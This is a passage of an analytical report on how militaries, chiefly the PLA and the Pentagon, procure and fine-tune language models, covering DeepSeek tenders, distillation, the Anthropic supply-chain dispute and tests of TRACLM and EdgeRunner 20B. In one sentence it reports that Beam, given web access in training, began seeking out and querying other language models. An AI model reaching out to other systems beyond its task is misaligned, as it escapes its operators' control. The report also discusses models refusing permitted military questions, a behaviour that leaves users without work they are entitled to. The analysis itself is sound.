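PLA authors give two main reasons for choosing DeepSeek, one political and the other cost. Politically, they value what Chinese officials call "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over their own systems. On cost, PLA researchers say DeepSeek needs less computing power and can run on Huawei chips that are less advanced than the best alternatives, according to Cheung and Lau. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the larger PLA contractors, sells computers with Huawei processors and advertises their Chinese components.

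Some of the technical praise is hard to believe. An NUDT paper claims that DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than "GPT-4-class systems". But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so the figure cannot come from a direct measurement of the difference.

Other PLA experts have doubts. Some at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy say R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles and prefer V3 for that purpose. This is puzzling, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of weights. More usefully, they warn that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes have also reported uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. According to Cheung and Lau, several powerful institutions in the PLA support DeepSeek but want it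 to pass military testing first.

### What PLA units have asked for

The clearest requests for language models come from McFaul and Bresnick, Haver and the records that IANS describes. Several ask for staff and intelligence work:

- In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilding company sought tools to prepare documents for a model that would support its science and technology intelligence.
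- In November 2024 what was probably a PLA body sought a system that would search online data for early signs of infectious disease.
- In April 2025 an unnamed military or defence-industry buyer wanted to collect and translate news and social media, with a large model to answer questions and write reports.
- In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

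Others concern operations more directly:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attack and defence. It was to work with DeepSeek and other models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a system for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles.
- A further request called for DeepSeek to work with systems for propaganda and "psychological attack".
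- In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.
- A notice of 10 July, apparently 2026, again specified DeepSeek for a cyber range.

The July notice uses the same phrases about attack and penetration as the one from Anhui. It may be for a second stage of the same project, or it may mean that the first attempt failed.

The first group supports the premise that armed forces want language models largely for staff, language and analysis work. An open-weight model can do most of these tasks tolerably well, and a rival's better translator does not make a military's own translations worse. The second group is harder to reconcile with the idea that open-weight models are enough. A unit that trains people to break into networks will care whether the other side's software finds weaknesses first, and a commander will care whether the opposing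 commander gets advice sooner.

The wider requests for AI were similarly mixed. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* lists requests for systems to support commanders' decisions, detect American ships and submarines, counter satellites, recognise faces and gaits, and make and detect deepfakes. The PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. Most requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. CSET interprets this as a sign of experimentation, and a unit probably could not build and properly test a large command system in that time.

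The NORINCO patent describes the most ambitious plan for intelligence work. Engineers would fine-tune a ChatGLM model on public sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They would build nine datasets from this material, and military specialists would check the examples for fine-tuning. The model would also retrieve recent intelligence. NORINCO's institute claims the system could support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The Chinese patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but the grant does not show that anyone has built the system or that a PLA unit would hand over such sensitive data.

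### How far the documents reach

A tender shows that a unit wanted something, but not that it received it. If the tender names DeepSeek, officials probably thought the model could do the job. Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied the AI-powered robot dogs that the PLA sought in November 2024. Award notices are better evidence because they name a winner, although the software may still arrive late, work badly or go unused.

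Patents are weaker evidence of use than their technical detail suggests. An application shows that an institution has described a method and wants rights over it, but the applicants may not have run the models they name. One application that Haver describes, from the Academy of Military Science, mentions Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released, so the applicants were evidently listing well-known models. A count of patents that mention Llama or DeepSeek therefore measures interest better than use.

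A paper usually shows that its authors ran an experiment under conditions they chose. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the timing is right, the speed matters only if the assessments are good, and checking that would require comparing them with the planners' own.

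Vendors have a reason to exaggerate, as Haver warns. DataExa, which supplies intelligence software to the PLA, says its military model serves more than 70 uses, but few outsiders could check that. TRS, another supplier, says in its 2024 annual report that it adopted a DeepSeek model and then produced an open-source intelligence model, whose customers include NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University. Named customers in an annual report are more credible than DataExa's claim, and on this basis Haver judges that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence. But both named customers are universities, which may have bought the model for teaching or research.

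In procurement records alone, she found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, but only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence and another 15 that she could not confirm. Statements by users would be better evidence, but there are few. In May 2025 a senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek. He was talking about aircraft research, not use by a unit in the field.

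The latest official evidence has similar limits. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. According to IANS, they reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors had discussed. They also did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They were arguing for limits on Chinese models and for an American alternative, so they had good reason to report such an operation if they could do so without revealing secrets.

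Public documents can also understate what the PLA has done, because China treats the details of its weapons and their deployment as state secrets and its most sensitive units have no reason to publicize their work. One can reasonably conclude that the PLA has bought and tested tools that use DeepSeek, and that some staff probably use them for routine work. The public evidence does not show whether those tools have improved the PLA's performance in any operation.

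### American chips and American teachers

The PLA has been slower to switch chips than models. Reuters found that NUDT and a group of universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications citing Nvidia's A100 over two years, and 15 citing Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since 2022, and Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had bought theirs before then. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was turning more to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, but Reuters could not confirm this.

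WireScreen, a company that investigates Chinese businesses, found about 500 attempts to obtain Nvidia hardware in 3,800 military procurement records from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than these records show. That is a fair point about frontier training, but adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run two models, which it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. DeepSeek's well-known 70B model is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on R1's output, so the laboratory may have wanted to run a model with an American base.

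Chinese researchers also use American closed models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, including over 60 that Cheung had analysed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China.

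The 80 documents include work that does not copy American language models. In one, NUDT researchers used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone and keep working when communications failed. Cheung nevertheless sees a systematic effort to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones that the PLA can control.

The American models in these examples were modest. The unit's paper appeared in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was long out of date, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of its family. The researchers may have had nothing better, or may have found these models good enough. A halt to frontier training would not stop this work, because existing models could still produce training data as long as Chinese researchers could access them. But it would deprive the PLA of stronger models to learn from later, both American models and successors to the Chinese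 models its contractors now adapt.

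## Defence use in the United States and allied countries

In November 2024, Meta allowed American agencies and contractors to use Llama for national security work, shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted the model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He argued that responsible use of open models would strengthen global security and help the United States in the race to lead in AI.

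Until Meta changed its policy, its licence's ban on military use probably restrained American forces more than Chinese ones. An American contractor that broke the ban would have risked a lawsuit and perhaps its reputation with the Pentagon, while the PLA's researchers had broken it with no visible consequences.

Some contractors took up the offer at once. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on 4 November that it had put Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. It also wanted Llama to help write code, analyse data and improve business processes. This is mostly office work, so it is weak evidence of how soldiers might use the model.

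### Defense Llama

In *Defense Llama* (2024), the contractor Scale AI says it fine-tuned Llama 3 for American national security missions. Meta was among Scale's investors, according to Fortune (2024). Scale offers the model only in government-controlled environments, through Donovan, its platform for government users. It suggests using the model to plan military or intelligence operations and to understand an adversary's vulnerabilities. A later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, adds target analysis and still lists Llama 3 as the base model, although Meta has since released newer ones.

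DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that officials were already trying Defense Llama on several classified networks when Scale announced it. It also reports that Scale had spent the previous year on the work. Llama 3 was less than seven months old at the time, so Scale must have started with an earlier model or with the training data. Scale also seems to have started well before Meta publicly allowed military use.

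The best-known criticism of Defense Llama is about an advertisement in which Scale showed the model answering a question about how to destroy a building from the air. Experts told The Intercept (2024) that the advice was terrible. Scale replied that it does not intend its marketing to represent the product's abilities accurately. That is an odd defence, because outsiders had little else to judge the model by apart from a demonstration to DefenseScoop.

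Scale chose the bad answer as an example for its advertisement, and apparently nobody with experience of targeting checked it, though one bad answer does not prove that the model gives bad advice in use. As with ChatBIT, fine-tuning can teach a model to write like a military specialist without making its answers reliable. Only tests by people who know the task could show whether officers should rely on Defense Llama. Other American projects, including the Army's TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B, have adapted smaller open models to military work.

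### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. American forces could use Claude there through Maven, military software from the data company Palantir, and for many months they had few alternatives. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, they used Claude in the Iran war and in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

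Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, but it refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in February 2026 that a company should not impose policies beyond those Congress had passed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In remarks quoted by CBS News, he also worried that forces might get used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency.

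It is reasonable to worry that a model will refuse a request during a military operation, since a commander cannot easily replace it at that point and may not know in advance which requests it will refuse. Pentagon officials gave Anthropic the example of a ballistic missile heading for the United States. That example is rather strained, because a ban on mass surveillance has nothing to do with missile defence and a ban on autonomous weapons would matter only if no human controlled the interceptors.

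On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out both:

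| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the statute covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The California judge also called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling reversed only one of the two designations, and since September the other has been enough to keep Claude out of defence work, although some reports treated the ruling as the end of the ban.

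Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to hear the case again. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

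### Why the dispute made open weights attractive

The appeals court's reasoning shows how much control the developer of a closed model has. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

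Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds, in Anthropic's favour, that the company had later fixed the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude once it was installed. The judges still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The developer of a closed model can limit a military customer through the contract, through the model's training, or by withholding access and updates. A ministry that has downloaded a model's weights keeps its access whatever the developer decides, and its engineers can try to remove any refusals of military requests by fine-tuning. The customer of a closed model usually needs the developer's help to do that.

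Open-weight models still come with licences, which can restrict how they are used. Meta's licence barred military use until the company made an exception. The start-up Reflection planned to release its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what users do with the software. A defence ministry that wants to avoid another dispute like the one with Anthropic therefore has to check the model's licence.

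The National Law Review article points out that the September ruling could apply well beyond Anthropic. Under the majority's interpretation, a software company might be a supply-chain risk merely because it can send updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. Weights on the government's own computers carry neither risk. An open model may still refuse some requests because of its training, so it could still be designated a supply-chain risk, but the department would have less reason to do so.

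### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with leading technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. Michael told CNBC that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the partner it had relied on "didn't really want to work with us". The department had therefore signed up several suppliers, including open-source ones, which he called "a new effort here at the department". His remarks are the most direct official link between the Anthropic dispute and the interest in open weights. Officials had already been trying Defense Llama on classified networks 18 months earlier, so he may have meant that agreements with the developers themselves were new.

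Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later, and the Wall Street Journal described Amazon as still negotiating, so some reports count only six or seven companies. The approval covers Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for networks that hold secret material, and Impact Level 7, an informal label for its most sensitive networks.

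Only Nvidia and Reflection joined mainly as suppliers of open models. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron family, which can power agents that carry out tasks on their own. Reflection, in which Nvidia has invested, specialises in open models but had not released any. Its spokeswoman called the agreement a "shared understanding" and a "first step", which suggests the company had not yet promised to deliver a particular product.

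The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available on classified networks or how much it was paying. A spokesperson said some of the companies were already under contract, while others were still settling the details. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reports that the tools would be available through GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform. But Breaking Defense describes that platform as unclassified, so it is not clear how users of classified networks would reach the tools.

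The purpose given in the announcement is to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave. Open weights would help with this, but so would contracts with several closed suppliers. Closed suppliers have also been fairly accommodating. Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*.

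In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, much the same uses that Anthropic refused to allow. If the contract works as OpenAI describes, the Pentagon has accepted limits from one closed developer that resemble those it rejected from another. It would still have some reason to want models whose developers have no say in how it uses them.

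### What the open suppliers have delivered

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October, five months after the Pentagon agreement (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*). It published the weights and its methods for the later stages of training on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The Pentagon had therefore approved Reflection as a supplier for its most sensitive networks before anyone outside the company could test its models.

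Beam is a respectable model but not a leading one. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 81.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Beam scored 44.4 and the DeepSeek model 74.2. The Pentagon is unlikely to run Chinese weights on a secret network, so the models that matter to it are American. Beam is far behind the best closed American models on Artificial Analysis' general index.

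Reflection says that Beam performs about as well as GLM 5.2 on advanced reasoning tests while using a quarter to a third of the computation. Help Net Security warns that the company's formula leaves out several parts of the computation, including processing the user's input. Any saving would let a ministry serve more people with the same chips. It would not make Beam much easier to carry into the field, because the computer must store all 501 billion weights even though the model uses only 23 billion at a time.

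When Beam had web access during training, it began to look for other language models and send them queries. It would not be able to reach public models from a secure, air-gapped network, but administrators would still need to control which internal systems it could call, especially if those systems held data that some users were not allowed to see.

Nemotron has a more definite route into government through Palantir. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that Palantir will build customised Nemotron models for American agencies and run them on air-gapped networks. Agencies would train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights. They could keep improving the models with new data and user feedback, without a connection to NVIDIA or Palantir's other customers. An agency with such a model would not have to worry that its supplier might change which uses it allows.

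But the announcement is Nvidia's own account of a plan to use its models on its chips. Nvidia names no military user in it, and its examples of government work are civilian, such as food safety and highway safety. Palantir's position in military software makes defence use likely, though the announcement does not establish it. Nvidia also promises models of "frontier quality", which is hard to believe as a general claim because Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored below even Beam on the general index. A customised model might come close to the frontier on a narrow task for which an agency had plenty of good data. It is unclear whether Nemotron or Beam is yet in regular use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

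### GenAI.mil and the everyday use of closed models

Far more is public about the Pentagon's unclassified AI. The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had also planned to include Claude until the dispute with Anthropic. The three available models are all closed and are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

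GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). By the end of August it had just over 1.7 million, somewhat more than half the people eligible. TechRadar describes them as active users, but RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*, which cites the Pentagon's press release, calls them unique users. A unique user may have logged in only once, so the figure shows how many people have tried the platform rather than how many depend on it. The total grew little over the summer, perhaps because most of those who were curious had already tried it.

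Much of the work on GenAI.mil is undemanding. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. It suggests Grok for market research by procurement staff and for managing supply chains. A well-adapted open model could probably do most of this, so the Pentagon's choice of closed models is poor evidence that the work requires them. Google and OpenAI could offer a finished service that many staff already knew from home, and the department had less need to keep the weights itself on an unclassified network.

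The platform's popularity shows that a large military will not necessarily choose open models just because they are good enough. Somebody has to host the models, build software around them and help users when something goes wrong. A closed developer does much of this as part of its service, while a ministry that downloads weights must do it itself or pay a contractor such as Palantir or Scale.

### Allied forces

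Meta extended its 2024 permission to use Llama beyond the United States, giving similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. These countries share intelligence closely with the United States, so a common base model could make it easier to exchange software and fine-tuning data. The offer alone is not evidence that any of their armed forces used Llama.

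Allied ministries have a stronger reason than the Pentagon to want open weights. The Pentagon worries that a company might refuse to serve it, while the June 2026 cut-off showed foreign customers that the American government could stop a willing company from serving them. France and South Korea are also supporting their own models.

American officials have a commercial and diplomatic reason to encourage allies to adopt American open models. The Wall Street Journal reports that officials see these models as an alternative to the open models Chinese companies hope to sell abroad. Clegg made a similar argument for Llama. But allies also seek access to closed models for the most demanding work, and NATO has arranged to use OpenAI's cyber models.

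### Insurance more than replacement

On the public evidence, the Pentagon uses open models to supplement closed ones. When it had to replace Claude, it turned largely to other closed developers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials were preparing to finish replacing Claude while introducing frontier models tuned for military use. The work had apparently overrun the 180 days originally allowed. The Pentagon may use open models more on classified networks than outsiders can see, particularly in small systems for a single office or mission, but no public evidence suggests that it now relies mainly on them.

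At least one agency seems to have valued a model's ability above independence from its supplier. In May, Breaking Defense cited reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the administration's ban. Mythos was reportedly significantly capable in cyber warfare. If the reports were correct, the agency saw no adequate substitute among open or closed models and was willing to use a supplier that the Pentagon had just called a security risk.

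Open-weight models are valuable to the Pentagon mainly as a fallback if it loses a supplier. Their usefulness as a fallback depends on the task. If every closed developer withdrew tomorrow, an adapted Nemotron or Beam could probably take over much of the drafting and summarising, but analysts who used Mythos to find flaws in software would lose a great deal of capability.

A restraint agreement might make this insurance more important. At present, a ministry that loses access to the best closed model can expect a competitor to match that model within months. If frontier training stopped, the company with the best model would keep its lead and have more power to insist on its own terms.

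## How open models are adapted for military work and how well they do it

An open-weight model is a useful fallback only if engineers can make it good enough at military work. Many companies claim to have done this, but few have published their methods or how they measured the results. Two American teams have published both. An Army research centre fine-tuned three small open models in 2023 and 2024, and the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned a larger one in 2025. Both teams used text from military publications and tested mainly whether the models had learned their contents. In 2026 other researchers tested models on planning and tactical decisions, but they used general models that had not been adapted for military work.

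### TRACLM

The Army's project grew out of an experiment in October 2022, when analysts from The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) had to interpret each day's results almost as they came in. They used T0, an open model with three billion parameters, to summarise documents, sort them by topic and gauge their tone. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but faltered on Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The analysts could not have switched to a commercial model, because they were working on classified networks and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

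TRAC then tried to teach open models the Army's language. Its researchers downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents, including regulations, field manuals and technical manuals, from the Army's publications website. The text came to about 82 million tokens.

They called the models TRACLM. For version 1, they continued training a three-billion-weight model on the raw text. It could continue a passage of Army prose but could not reliably follow instructions. For version 2, they took a newer base model, Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and added a stage of training on 52,000 general questions and answers. This version answered questions but struggled with follow-ups. The researchers suspected that they had used too few examples, none of which were about the Army.

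For version 3 they generated their own:

1. They split the documents into chunks.
2. They had Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, write a question and answer from each chunk in each of several categories.
3. They had a model grade every pair and asked for a new one if it fell short, up to ten times.
4. They discarded material that never yielded a good pair.
5. They mixed the remaining pairs, about 500,000, with about 300,000 general ones, and trained Mistral-7B on the mixture in three passes.

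The training run took 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or about 72 hours including generating the examples. A model wrote the questions, so TRAC did not need officers to write half a million of them.

Ruiz and Sell compare TRACLM with Zephyr, a general chatbot that other researchers built from the same Mistral model. They asked both how to get Class III and Class V supplies to an advancing brigade. TRACLM correctly identified these classes as fuel and ammunition, while Zephyr described them as consumables and repair parts. Ruiz and Sell also credit TRACLM with "perfect recall" of the Army's eight principles of sustainment (supply and support), but it listed "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". A user who relied on the model to learn the list would have had little chance of catching this mistake.

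### MilBench and the newer base model

To measure progress, TRAC built a set of tests called MilBench. One test has 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at West Point and the Army's staff college. Four others have 10,000 items each, on tasks such as filling in a missing word in a military text or judging whether one sentence follows another. The overall average also includes two general tests, of knowledge and truthfulness. In the table below, the average for the five Army tests is calculated from the published scores.

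| Model | Army exam questions | Judging whether one sentence follows another | Five Army tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM version 3 | 69.9 | 85.6 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.8 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.3 | 57.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 | 63.1 |

Fine-tuning helped. TRACLM scored nine points higher on the exam questions than Mistral's general chatbot, which is built on the same base model. It also scored higher on general knowledge, so training on Army material had not reduced the model's general knowledge.

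TRACLM did less well against Llama 3, which Meta released about seven months after Mistral-7B. Without any Army training, Llama 3 scored three points higher on the exam questions. With only 577 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is safer to treat the two as level. TRACLM still did better across the five Army tests, but about three quarters of its lead came from judging whether one sentence follows another, which has little to do with a staff officer's work.

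TRAC's fine-tuning and Meta's newer base model produced roughly the same gain on the exam questions, but a restraint agreement would leave states with only fine-tuning. Llama 3 with the same Army training would probably have beaten both models, so the two gains might have added up.

TRACLM could handle only 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) at a time, so it could not summarise a long transcript. Its output contained more fabrications as it approached that limit. It also sometimes named OpenAI as its creator, an error that came from the general training examples. Ruiz and Sell advise users to verify all its output and urge "extreme caution" before anyone builds it into an Army system. TRACLM is now more useful as a record of the method than as a guide to what open models can do.

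### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner's engineers used much the same method on a better base model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). One language model summarised each military document. Another wrote several question-and-answer pairs from each chunk of the document, using the summary as context, which made the pairs more accurate. A third model passed, corrected or discarded each pair. The engineers ended up with 1.6 million records.

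The team made more than 40 full training runs and found that it had to change the weights in very small steps. In two runs with otherwise similar settings, the error on infantry questions was 35% above the finished model's with the smaller step size and 515% above it with a step size ten times larger. Small batches of examples disturbed the way the model reasoned. Adding model-written reasoning to the examples made the results worse, perhaps because, as the engineers say, they aimed to add knowledge, not improve reasoning.

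That is an important limit of the method, because the ability to reason with new facts comes largely from the base model. But the team did little damage to gpt-oss-20b's existing abilities. On six general tests at three reasoning settings, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly worse than its base model only once, on school mathematics at the lowest setting.

The model is small enough to run on a laptop. The engineers measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro, while GPT-5 produced 155 through OpenAI's service. A soldier with no network connection could therefore get a paragraph in several seconds. Units without a connection cannot use GPT-5, so for them the important comparison is between a small adapted model and no model.

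### Does EdgeRunner 20B match GPT-5?

FitzGerald and colleagues claim that their model, EdgeRunner, has reached "military task parity" with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model. They tested both models on four sets of questions at three reasoning settings. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, and as a tie otherwise. The table gives EdgeRunner's errors relative to GPT-5's at the same setting, calculated from the paper's figures.

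| Test set | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 5% fewer (tie) | 27% fewer (tie) | 35% fewer (win) |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 8% fewer (tie) | 32% more (tie) | 69% more (loss) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more (tie) | 39% more (tie) | 9% fewer (tie) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (loss) | 5% fewer (win) | 5% fewer (win) |

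EdgeRunner won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. This is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop, but most of the evidence for parity comes from the ties, and a tie here means only that the test could not detect a difference between the models. On the 142 cyber questions, the results at medium reasoning are consistent with EdgeRunner making anywhere from half to twice as many errors as GPT-5. To show equivalence, the engineers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to a soldier, then show that the real difference was smaller. Only the set of 5,000 questions is large enough for that, and the models' results on it were close.

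The combat medicine result is the most worrying. GPT-5 made fewer errors at high reasoning than at medium, while EdgeRunner made more, and the gap between them was too large to attribute to chance. A medic who trusted the claim that EdgeRunner matches GPT-5 might turn up the reasoning setting for a difficult case and get a worse answer.

The paper also gives only relative errors. On the cyber questions at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5. That would put EdgeRunner at 93% if GPT-5 answered 95% correctly, which hardly matters, but at 44% if GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. The company keeps its absolute scores and questions private for security reasons, but it invites American service members and civil servants to request an audit.

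The way the engineers wrote the questions may have favoured their model, EdgeRunner. They generated three of the four test sets with a version of the pipeline that had produced the training data, and three Army officers then checked the questions. The engineers used different prompts for the tests and removed exact and near duplicates. But a differently worded question about the same passage could pass that filter, and EdgeRunner may have learned the style of answer that the pipeline tends to produce. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set from scratch, and on it EdgeRunner made more errors than GPT-5 at two of three settings. That set is too small to show whether the pipeline explains EdgeRunner's better results on the other sets.

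A language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers. This is a reasonable way to mark thousands of short replies, but answers may get credit for sounding like the manual. The same weakness made ChatBIT's scores hard to interpret.

Both models also answered from memory. In practice, a ministry would use retrieval to give the model passages from its manuals, as EdgeRunner's own product does. Given the right passage, GPT-5 would probably lose much less from its lack of training on Army doctrine, so the test overstates the value of fine-tuning for anyone with a good search system.

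The paper also gives no score for the original gpt-oss-20b on the military questions, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. It lists a model trained on one pass through the data that did about as well as the final model, which was trained on ten. This suggests that either most of the benefit came early or there was little benefit at all.

A typical test question is how artillery units provide counterfire when an enemy is jamming communications, and the reference answer is a single sentence. Someone who can answer it knows some doctrine, but might still write a poor fire plan. FitzGerald and colleagues say a small model can match a cloud one on uses that include vehicle maintenance and the synthesis of military plans, but they tested neither. A model may also refuse to give an answer it knows. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals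 in Military Large Language Models*, found that EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of 221 realistic questions that Army veterans had written as likely to trigger refusals.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with considerably better models, so a model that matches GPT-5 would no longer be at the frontier. This may not matter much for questions about doctrine, because newer models don't make those questions any harder. The results are decent evidence that a small open model can serve as a reference assistant for soldiers, but weak evidence about military work that takes hours, involves conflicting documents or has no answer in a manual.

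### How little computation adaptation takes

An A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. TRAC ran four of them for 26 hours, or 93,600 seconds. At peak speed, they would have done about 1.2 × 10^20 operations (4 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 93,600). The true figure must be lower because chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data.

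Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 3, a frontier model that xAI released in February 2025, is about four million times TRAC's upper limit. Even Kimi K2.5 took around 50,000 times as many operations as that limit.

EdgeRunner's paper does not give the total computation used in training, but its details allow a rough upper limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion weights for each token. If each of the 1.6 million records had filled the 4,096 tokens that the team allowed, ten passes would have processed 66 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 1.4 × 10^21 operations. Forty such runs would have used about a hundredth of Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5.

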